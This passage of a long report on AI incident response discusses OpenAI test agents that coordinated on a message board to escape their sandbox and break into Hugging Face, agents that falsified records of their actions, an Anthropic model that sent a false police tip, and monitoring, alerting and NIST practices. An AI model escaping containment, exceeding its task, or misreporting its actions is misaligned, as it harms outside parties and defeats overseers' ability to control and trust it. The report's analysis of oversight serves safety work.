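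OpenAI could also have monitored the riskiest attempts more closely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board. A laboratory could therefore concentrate its monitoring on long attempts at tasks that no model has solved. OpenAI worked out these figures after the attack, but the test's creators had already warned that some of the tasks might be impossible.

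### Investigating with AI assistants

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They had around 1,300 transcripts to examine, most of them very long, so they used AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading.

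These assistants made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so its assistants might have overlooked or excused behaviour they shared with the agents. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. A model from another company would probably have been a more independent check.

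The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had made the record of an action differ from what they had done. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments. Their automated search missed at least one case they knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators also took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. With a sample of 100, that figure is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, but it is still far more useful than assuming that nothing is missing.

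Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording.

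### How long other incidents stayed hidden

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems, but some people affected by an AI agent never see what it did. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, so it never reached an investigator who might have complained.

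| Incident in 2026 | From event to discovery by the company | From discovery to telling those affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, from July 11 | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| Anthropic model sends a false police tip, July 18 | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | Not reported | Not reported | 84 days |
| Google model breaches three companies, May | Not reported | Not reported | About four months until Google confirmed it |

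The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI. Those for the false tip come from a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, which also reports what Anthropic told the police. The last two rows are less certain because they are based on an opinion article, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, which gives only the overall delays. Google may have known about its case long before confirming it.

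In the Philadelphia case, the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Nearly nine-tenths of it passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened, so notifying the police on the day it found out would have shortened the delay by only nine days. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* suggests one reason why the tip was hard to find. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy things, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden sending forms. A monitor that looked only for broken instructions could have missed the false tip.

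Typical delays are probably longer than the table suggests, because it can include only incidents that somebody found and a company disclosed. If another agent sent a false report in July and nobody has noticed it yet, the delay is already longer than Anthropic's, but the table can't include it.

As with reports of near misses, a rising number of disclosures doesn't prove that agents are behaving worse, because companies may be searching harder. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts from four laboratories between July and October, and estimates the real number at more than 80. Anthropic, for example, found three cases of unauthorised access by searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and its record would have looked better if it hadn't searched. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that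 those tests dated back to April.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI mainly widened the range of model activity it monitors. It already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write out while they work, but it had concentrated on agents that helped its staff write code. The July attack came from research tests, which it had monitored less closely. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the tests and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It aims to monitor every task in which a model can use tools.

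OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, on-call staff let the test continue even though responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The new rule would probably have required them to stop the test.

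Such a rule takes a lot of staff time if there are many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raises a serious alert about 1% of them. At 30 minutes each, the 300 false alarms would take staff 150 hours. Staff would then be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or make the monitor less sensitive. Measuring the false-alarm rate is therefore as important as measuring the catch rate.

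OpenAI has published some early results, mostly from replaying the attack. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face and at least nine days before the July 19 alert. Another monitor, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested. But an attack is easier to catch once investigators have studied it. OpenAI's plan gives no catch rate for other kinds of misbehaviour and no false-alarm rate. The company is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls. These probes could supply such figures, much as seeded errors do at a claims desk.

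On September 16, OpenAI also introduced a way for any employee to report a model that acts against its instructions or safety limits. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. This is less independent than a typical airline's reporting system. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes how OpenAI then sorts the cases:

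| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose with little further work | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, perhaps including notice to outsiders | No fixed time |

OpenAI published six reports with the announcement. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it had discovered one of the problems on August 9 and another on May 25, so the public learned of them 38 and 114 days later. The new targets are much shorter, but they don't cover the complicated cases that outsiders may most need to know about. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have counted as complicated.

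A publication deadline also doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices a problem. In October 2025, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source for its own answer. This appears to be one of the cases that Financial Express lists as discovered on May 25, 2026. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that it had ended the automated testing behind the false tip and added another validation step to future tests. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The company described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Fewer incidents in later reports would be weak evidence that the changes had worked, unless Anthropic searched just as thoroughly as before.

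The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of companies' worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could speak with the company's researchers and request more data, but they couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, and they didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

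### Ten practices from the US government

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents that arise while organisations train and test AI agents. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" (SI) because of an executive order that ExecutiveGov describes. The table draws on summaries in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

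| Stage | Practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Set technical controls | Give agents only the access their tasks need |
| Prepare | 2. Get staff and procedures ready | Hold drills and assess the risks before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Set traps that reveal agents outside their permitted area |
| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from monitoring software and logs |
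| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence | Keep the model, its environment and time-stamped logs |
| Respond | 6. Stop the activity | Shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Check containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected | Notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised |
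| Report | 9. Notify the government | Share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publish details as early as feasible |

Several of these practices address weaknesses that the July attack exposed. Under Practice 6, OpenAI would have paused similar agents and removed hidden communication channels. Practice 5 includes checking the evidence with models from outside the family involved in an incident, whereas Wijk and colleagues relied on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

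Practice 7 applies to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7, a day after it rebuilt the server. Replaying the June takeover would have shown whether the new restrictions blocked the old route, but it might still have missed the danger, because the agents escaped the second time through a different weakness. Monitors that could recognise escape attempts by any route would have been a better safeguard than repairing one piece of software.

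The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that one or more agents take without instruction and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

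The word "implicit" would help with cases like the false police tip, where no rule prohibited sending forms but Anthropic presumably didn't want its model to invent evidence about a murder. Whether the tip counts as an incident or a near miss depends on whether the action was "significant", and two companies could reasonably disagree about that. Their incident counts wouldn't be comparable unless they settled such cases the same way.

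An action doesn't count as "uninstructed" if an attacker caused it, such as by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This rule separates agents that exceed their task on their own from agents that someone has tricked. But it may be hard to apply when agents give each other orders. Many agents in the July attack acted on requests from other agents, and the investigators note that they may have treated these requests as instructions. The attack as a whole would clearly count as uninstructed, but it's less clear whether each agent's actions would.

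The practices are voluntary, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response for AI and examine how monitoring and logging should change. Participants at a NIST workshop had warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as happened at OpenAI on July 19.

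### What affected outsiders would need

The TechRadar article objects that the guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It says that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and that none of the affected companies was training or testing such an agent at the time. Its writer co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to protect themselves.

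Practice 8 of the guidance covers notifying these outsiders, including those whose systems an agent only used on its way to another target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with the people who respond. But it is written for the laboratory and gives outsiders little help in noticing an intrusion or cleaning up afterwards. The TechRadar article points out that a laboratory can revoke credentials it controls, but an affected company has to find and revoke any access that an agent obtained inside its systems.

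Outsiders also need to keep their records long enough to investigate incidents that are reported late. The article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. Suppose a laboratory's test agent sends a fabricated claim to the invented insurer, and the laboratory reports it after 84 days, as in the Medicare case. If the insurer keeps logs for 90 days, it would have six days to save the ones that show what the agent submitted and whether anyone acted on it. If the laboratory took four months to report the claim, those logs would already be gone.

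## Can organisations afford to learn by trial and error?

Organisations use audits and incident investigations to learn about errors that have already happened. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said in October 2026 that he had resigned partly because the company relies too much on learning this way. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable.

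Since the 1980s, researchers who study hazardous technology have disagreed about a similar question. Some think a careful organisation can catch nearly all its errors in time, while others think certain systems will have disasters however careful people are.

### Releasing a system in order to learn about it

OpenAI releases systems in steps, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The main argument for this approach is that use reveals what tests can't. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI needs to see the technology in the real world to develop it further. Brockman was explaining a choice of products, not a safety policy, but the reasoning is the same. At the invented claims desk, no test before launch could have shown that reviewers would gradually come to catch only 40%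 of errors.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea. In replies collected by the newsletter thezvi, he still accepts that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objects to releasing products with known flaws, because this speeds up releases without speeding up learning. The insurer learns something when it gives a new model a tenth of the claims to see how reviewers respond. If it releases a model that it already knows overlooks add-ons, families are harmed and the insurer learns nothing new.

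An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied to Brundage that iterative deployment had been a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment. This assumes that people can recover from the error that reveals the danger. Iterative deployment also does not prevent harm done during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

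### Robinson's case for getting it right the first time

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson says that trial and error worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He wants AI laboratories to run like commercial airports or nuclear power plants, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other safeguards catch the mistake. He asks for "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

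Robinson proposes two changes. The first is to hire people who already know how to run dangerous technology. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and, as far as he knows, never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. The second is to do new science before building much more capable models, so that people can be confident the models will make safe choices when unobserved. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that nobody yet knows how to achieve this. Experts from aviation could therefore help a laboratory much more with the first change than with the second.

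According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that the company is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports Robinson's complaint that OpenAI kept training and deploying the models it was publishing warnings about. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can pause some training runs and still move too fast overall.

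Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, agreed that the AI field has adopted too little professional safety engineering, and that practices adequate for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents.

### Organisations that have few accidents

Robinson's hope that laboratories could learn from other industries has support from research on high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to find out how people run them with so few accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes five habits that Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld identified from this work:

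- Staff are preoccupied with failure. They study near misses, and take a period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They resist simple explanations, and bring in people with different training to suggest others.
- A small group always knows the state of the whole operation.
- Teams practise improvising responses to surprises.
- Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can stop the work.

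A manager who cuts checking because reviewers are finding fewer errors does the opposite of the first habit. OpenAI lacked the third habit in early July 2026, when the leaders of its incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be highly reliable. His example is police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. Police at an event could have someone check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera couldn't do that while facing a person who may be armed.

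The research on these organisations shows that people can run hazardous systems for long periods with few accidents. It is weaker evidence that the five habits are the reason, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Other organisations may have had the same habits but more accidents because of bad luck.

### Why another safeguard can add risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good habits are enough to prevent serious accidents. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled means that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow called these "normal accidents" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are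 rare.

On this view, an extra safeguard can catch a fault, but it also adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons, also warned that people may relax when they know someone else is checking, and that managers may take bigger risks when they feel better protected. At the claims desk, reviewers might read drafts less closely once an automated monitor checks them too.

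Some evidence of this comes from aviation. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 incidents and accidents. Automated systems designed to deal with failures sometimes failed themselves, or raised false alerts that led crews to do the wrong thing. Hidden connections could also make supposedly separate backups fail together. Yet the crews played a central role in resolving these problems by changing which automated systems did what. Since all 18 cases involved something going wrong, they can't show how often backups prevented an accident.

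Perrow's theory is hard to test against the research on high reliability. If a careful organisation has an accident, reliability researchers can say it wasn't careful enough, and if it has none, Perrow's supporters can say it has been lucky so far.

### Spare capacity for surprises

Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Richard Cook helped found resilience engineering in the early 2000s. They assume that analysis will always miss some surprises, so an organisation needs people with the time and knowledge to adapt when one occurs.

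*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook and Allspaw, 2021) describes how this worked at a software company. Each team had its own engineer on call, but this broke down when several difficult incidents overlapped. Eight experienced engineers and managers then formed a support group and took turns being on call. At first, the engineers handling an incident often asked for help too late because they were absorbed in the problem or overconfident. A member of the group therefore wrote a program that called in support automatically when an incident became long or severe enough.

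Some incidents ended sooner, and the other senior engineers could get on with their own work. But then members began to leave, which increased the load on the rest. The company had to train replacements, limit how long people served and offer them money and recognition. Spare capacity is therefore a continuing expense, and an organisation under pressure to cut costs may see it as waste. The claims desk has no spare capacity if its reviewers are already too busy to read every draft properly.

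The arrangement also depends on the kind of incident, and suits those that are neither too rare nor too frequent, vary in seriousness and last between minutes and hours. A claims desk could plausibly meet those conditions, but an AI laboratory preparing for a catastrophe couldn't, because its staff would have no real cases to practise on.

### Disasters that people had warnings of

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that disasters happen because organisations fail, for social, political and economic reasons, to act on dangers that people already know about. (AUC, the area under the curve, measures a model's performance.) They reject the common belief that disasters are freak accidents, and list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn.

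| Lesson not learned | Example from an earlier failure | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are easy to underestimate | NASA lost track of the temperatures at which Challenger could safely launch | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives can defeat safety work | Boeing suppressed safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
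| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Soviet leaders demanded faster construction of nuclear plants before Chernobyl | Companies release test versions that customers come to depend on |
| People hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after an unwelcome stress test | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts don't make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators insisted they had followed procedure | Developers leave safety to filters and other models |
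| Organisations pass responsibility down | Uber's test driver took the blame when the whole system had failed | Employers blame the person who was supposed to check the AI |

The bank's case shows that a warning can do harm if people dislike it. The stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank's risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss.

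Investigators who know the outcome will find warnings more easily than people did at the time. Kroll's cases are all failures, so they can't show how often similar warnings were not followed by failure. But the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, supports the argument that organisations often fail to use what they know. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

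Appointing a devil's advocate may not help. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which one had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the team saw it as a formality. They think it matters more whether an organisation has agreed in advance that certain concerns will be decisive.

Internet companies do something like this in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running while developers constantly change them. Managers set an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept over a period. When a service exceeds it, developers delay new features. Leaders can overrule the delay, but they have to justify doing so afterwards. The invented insurer could treat its limit of 100 escaped errors a month as an error budget. At 120, it would install no new model and accept no extra volume until the number came down.

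Kroll and colleagues take this precedent to show that ordinary safety methods can apply to AI even though it constantly changes. They also point out that an error budget allows the right amount of failure, while safety engineering tries to avoid specified losses entirely. No monthly number of losses is acceptable when each one would bankrupt the insurer or kill thousands of people.

### When an organisation can afford to learn from errors

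Whether an organisation can rely mainly on finding and correcting its errors depends on three things.

| Condition | Invented claims desk | Training a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People can recover from the worst error | Usually, because the insurer can pay a refused claim later | Disputed |
| Detection is faster than the spread of harm | Usually, because errors affect one family at a time | Not always, because agents can act together within hours |
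| The system stays the same long enough for a lesson to apply | Partly, because policies change more slowly than models | Often not, because further training can change the model's behaviour |

Even at the claims desk, a late payment may not make up for a family losing their home. The insurer can make its errors easier to reverse, for instance by paying for temporary accommodation while a family appeals. An AI laboratory has fewer ways to reverse some decisions. If it publishes a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), it can't recall the copies. Robinson worries most that people could lose control of a system and be unable to shut it down.

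Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, calls the risk that AI will wipe out humanity "made-up" and compares it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow (Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*). If he is right, a laboratory's worst error may be damaging but repairable, and trial and error is easier to defend.

Experience can't settle this disagreement safely. Suppose each new model had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over 20 models, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. But after 20 models without a disaster, a laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance per model was below about 14%. It could therefore have a perfect record and still be running a risk that few people would accept.

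Early detection is worth more the faster harm spreads. At the desk, reviewers miss 36 overlooked add-ons a month, so finding that fault a month earlier spares 36 families. Suppose instead that an agent breaks into one computer and the number of compromised machines doubles every day. After nine days there are 512, but if someone stops the agent after six there are 64. The desk would face a similar problem if it let the AI send refusals without review.

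Lessons go out of date, as hazard analyses do. If the supplier updates the model every month, a warning to reviewers about the old model's typical mistakes may reach them several versions late. A list of add-ons taken from the policy database would still work, because it doesn't depend on which model writes the draft.

Laboratories also need lessons that apply beyond a single model or weakness. OpenAI's agents escaped by a second route after the first was blocked. A rule to stop the test after any confirmed escape would have applied to both.

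So the desk can use trial and error for most changes, provided it makes them in small steps, measures the results and compensates the people it harms. A laboratory can also learn this way from faults it can contain and reverse, such as an update that makes a programming assistant forgetful. But it can't sensibly rely mainly on trial and error to guard against an error that may be irreversible.

### How far the comparison with aviation and nuclear power goes

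Most of what AI companies can learn from aviation and nuclear power is about people. Staff in any industry get tired, rush to meet deadlines and hesitate to bring bad news, and most lessons from earlier disasters concern problems like these.

But these industries became safe partly through trial and error. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that they learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Society survived each disaster and could use what it had learned. Robinson is asking AI companies to reach a similar standard without having such accidents first.

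Aircraft also change slowly. An airline may fly the same type for decades, so a remedy found after one crash can protect passengers on many later flights in nearly identical aircraft. AI developers, by contrast, may replace a model within months. Even in aviation, a change can make old evidence misleading. Boeing argued that a subsystem was safe for the 737 MAX because it had performed well in a military tanker, but the new version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the aircraft for well over a year.

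Unlike a reactor, an AI model can look for ways out of its containment. Robinson points out that laboratories are training models that are increasingly able to escape from sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold them. A barrier that is adequate against random faults can be too weak to contain such models. For example, if 1,200 agents each make one independent escape attempt with a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%.

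Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, therefore thinks that even the culture Robinson wants would be too weak for AI far more capable than people. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, reject concern about hypothetical future inventions because it draws attention away from the risks of real systems. But they agree with Mowshowitz that AI companies should adopt much stronger safety practices now. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* similarly argues that the regulatory response should be much the same whether the danger is inherent in AI or comes from sloppy work.

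Regulators can ground an aircraft or close a reactor even if the operator objects. Robinson wants governments to require redundancy at AI companies too, and Kroll and colleagues argue that outside pressure is necessary wherever safety conflicts with a company's own interests. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, however, rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. According to Tom's Hardware, he said laboratories should shut down if their experiments have become unsafe, and pointed out that companies may face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. The threat of liability may make companies more careful, but courts can act only after the harm, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

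## How would one organisation set up such a programme?

An insurer can combine hazard analysis, measurement and investigation into one programme. Suppose the invented claims desk begins its third year as it ended the second, with 10,000 claims a month, an AI error rate of 2% and ten reviewers who catch 40% of the errors. The reviewers miss 120 errors a month, which is above the insurer's limit of 100. The budget, prices and thresholds below are also invented.

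### Who decides

The head of claims answers for the desk's decisions, but she also has to get 10,000 claims out each month, so she shouldn't measure what her reviewers miss. A detection lead does that instead. He inserts the seeded errors, runs the random re-checks and reports to the chief risk officer, so that the head of claims can't cut his samples in a busy month.

More people should be able to halt the AI than restart it. Any reviewer can hold a draft. The shift supervisor and the detection lead can each stop the AI from handling a type of claim, or switch it off, without asking anyone. Only the chief risk officer can switch it back on. A few hours of needless delay usually does less harm than a day of wrong refusals, though after a flood the delay could hurt families.

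The chief risk officer can also accept a risk, in writing and until a fixed date. Her bonus shouldn't depend on the desk's running costs. In January the desk is over its limit, and the list of add-ons that should bring it back under will take two months to build. She accepts 120 escaped errors a month until March 1, provided the desk takes on no new model and no extra claims before then. If the list is late, her acceptance lapses and the board has to decide.

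Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations have to appoint and train people for oversight because it doesn't arise by itself. They want some people to correct individual outputs, others to watch performance over weeks and change the system, and others to enforce legal and contractual duties. They also warn that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A reviewer who must release every draft by five o'clock, for example, has no power to hold back a harmful one.

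### Precedents from banking

Many companies divide these roles using the three-lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The people who deliver a service manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists challenge them, and internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. At the insurer, the head of claims, the detection lead and the audit department would fill these three roles.

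The model's popularity doesn't show that it works. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line.

US bank regulators provide a more detailed precedent. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on the risks of mathematical models. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get things changed. It no longer expects banks to review each model at least once a year, and leaves the timing to them.

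An insurer can borrow the idea of effective challenge, but the rest of the guidance fits the claims desk poorly. It isn't binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It tells banks to work out suitable controls for these themselves. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, says the regulators plan to ask banks how they use such systems. The Daily Record (2026) points out that such a request doesn't impose rules.

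The guidance also doesn't mention changes in the skill of the people who use a model, and this gap matters more here. It calls for banks to monitor whether a model still works as products, clients, data and markets change.

### The calendar

| When | What happens at the invented claims desk |
|---|---|
| Every week | The detection lead plants 25 seeded errors |
| Every month | Experienced adjusters from outside the desk re-check 300 random decisions, and technical staff rerun the fixed tests in case the supplier has changed the model |
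| Every quarter | Each reviewer settles 25 closed claims without the AI, and the supervisor rehearses switching it off |
| At each trigger | Analysts review the affected part of the hazard analysis before the change takes effect |
| Every December | Internal auditors examine the programme, and the board reviews the limits and the budget |

These intervals are a matter of judgement. NIST (2026) still lists the right cadence for monitoring among its open questions.

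Nobody knows whether 25 claims a quarter is enough practice to preserve a reviewer's skill. But the 250 claims the team settles would probably be enough to detect a fall in unaided accuracy from 97% to 90%, though not one from 97% to 95%.

The practice also shows how much the desk could do without the AI. A reviewer can settle about 12 claims a day by hand, so ten reviewers could handle roughly 2,500 a month, a quarter of the normal volume. The fallback plan therefore has to state which claims come first, such as those from families with nowhere to live, and where the insurer would find more adjusters.

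### Deciding in advance what a bad number means

A participant in the NIST workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that there was no clear plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly. The desk avoids this problem by agreeing on what it will do before it sees the number.

| Measure at the invented desk | Threshold | Owner | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated escaped errors | Over 100 a month | Head of claims | Accept no new model or extra volume, and open an investigation |
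| Catch rate on seeded errors | Under 30% in a month | Detection lead | Find the cause within two weeks, with a second reviewer on the riskiest tenth of drafts until then |
| Random re-checks | Seven or more wrong in 300 | Detection lead | Re-check 1,000 more and look for a shared cause |
| Accuracy without the AI | Under 94% in a quarter | Head of claims | Practise monthly, and keep every post for staff who can settle claims by hand |
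| Workload | Over 60 drafts per reviewer per day | Head of claims | Add reviewers or turn work away |
| New model version, on 1,000 past claims | Over 2% wrong, or more than three wrong refusals of claims the old version paid | Technical lead | Keep the old version, or keep the AI off the affected claims |
| Remedies after incidents | Nobody has checked the result within three months | Investigator | Report it to the chief risk officer |

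The threshold for the catch rate is based on the limit on escaped errors. With the list of add-ons in place, the AI makes 140 errors a month instead of 200. A catch rate of 40% lets 84 of them through, and a rate of 30% lets 98 through, which is just inside the limit. The threshold for re-checks allows for random variation. If 84 errors escape in 10,000 claims, a sample of 300 should contain two or three, and chance alone would produce seven or more in fewer than one month in 50.

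The workload threshold is a guess. Reviewers now handle about 48 drafts a day, and the insurer should change the threshold once it has seen how a heavier load affects the catch rate.

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Scores on seeded errors therefore shouldn't affect anyone's pay. Each reviewer also sees only about 130 seeded errors a year, which is too few to rank individuals fairly.

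### The budget, and an update in July

A review costs $5, a re-check costs $10, and a seeded error or a claim settled by hand costs $20. The plan includes a reserve because nobody knows in January what the supplier will release.

| Invented budget for the year | January plan | After the July update |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention: list of add-ons, tests of new versions | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Checking: routine review of drafts | $600,000 | $592,500 |
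| Checking: seeded errors and re-checks | $62,000 | $73,000 |
| Practice and claims settled by hand | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Investigation | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Reserve | $50,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $862,000 | $862,000 |

In June the supplier announces that a new version will replace the current one on July 1. The new version gets 12 of the 1,000 past claims wrong and the current one gets 14 wrong, but the new version fails the test because seven of its 12 errors are refusals of storm claims that the current version paid. It refused them because it misreads the date of the damage.

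The test set contains only 50 storm claims, so the estimate is rough. If it's right, the new version would wrongly refuse 70 of the desk's 500 storm claims each month, and reviewers would miss 42 of those refusals. Yet total escapes would fall from 84 to 72, so a manager who looked only at the total would have approved the update.

The chief risk officer allows the new version for everything except storm claims. The Federal Reserve similarly suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank needs a model before it has finished validating it. Reviewers settle storm claims by hand for three months while technical staff correct how the model receives dates. The reviewers are 97% accurate, so they get 15 storm claims a month wrong instead of 42. The desk also doubles its re-checks during these months and deliberately inserts some errors of the new kind. Without the reserve, the head of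 claims would have had to take time away from other reviews or install the faulty version.

By December the programme has prevented 567 escaped errors. The list of add-ons stopped 36 a month for ten months, settling storm claims by hand stopped 27 a month for three months, and the corrected dates stopped 42 a month for the last three. At $400 each, this saves the insurer about $227,000. The insurer has spent $268,000 on the programme, excluding routine review, so it has lost about $41,000. If we also count the $1,000 that each error costs a family, the programme is clearly worth its price.

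### Why success threatens the budget

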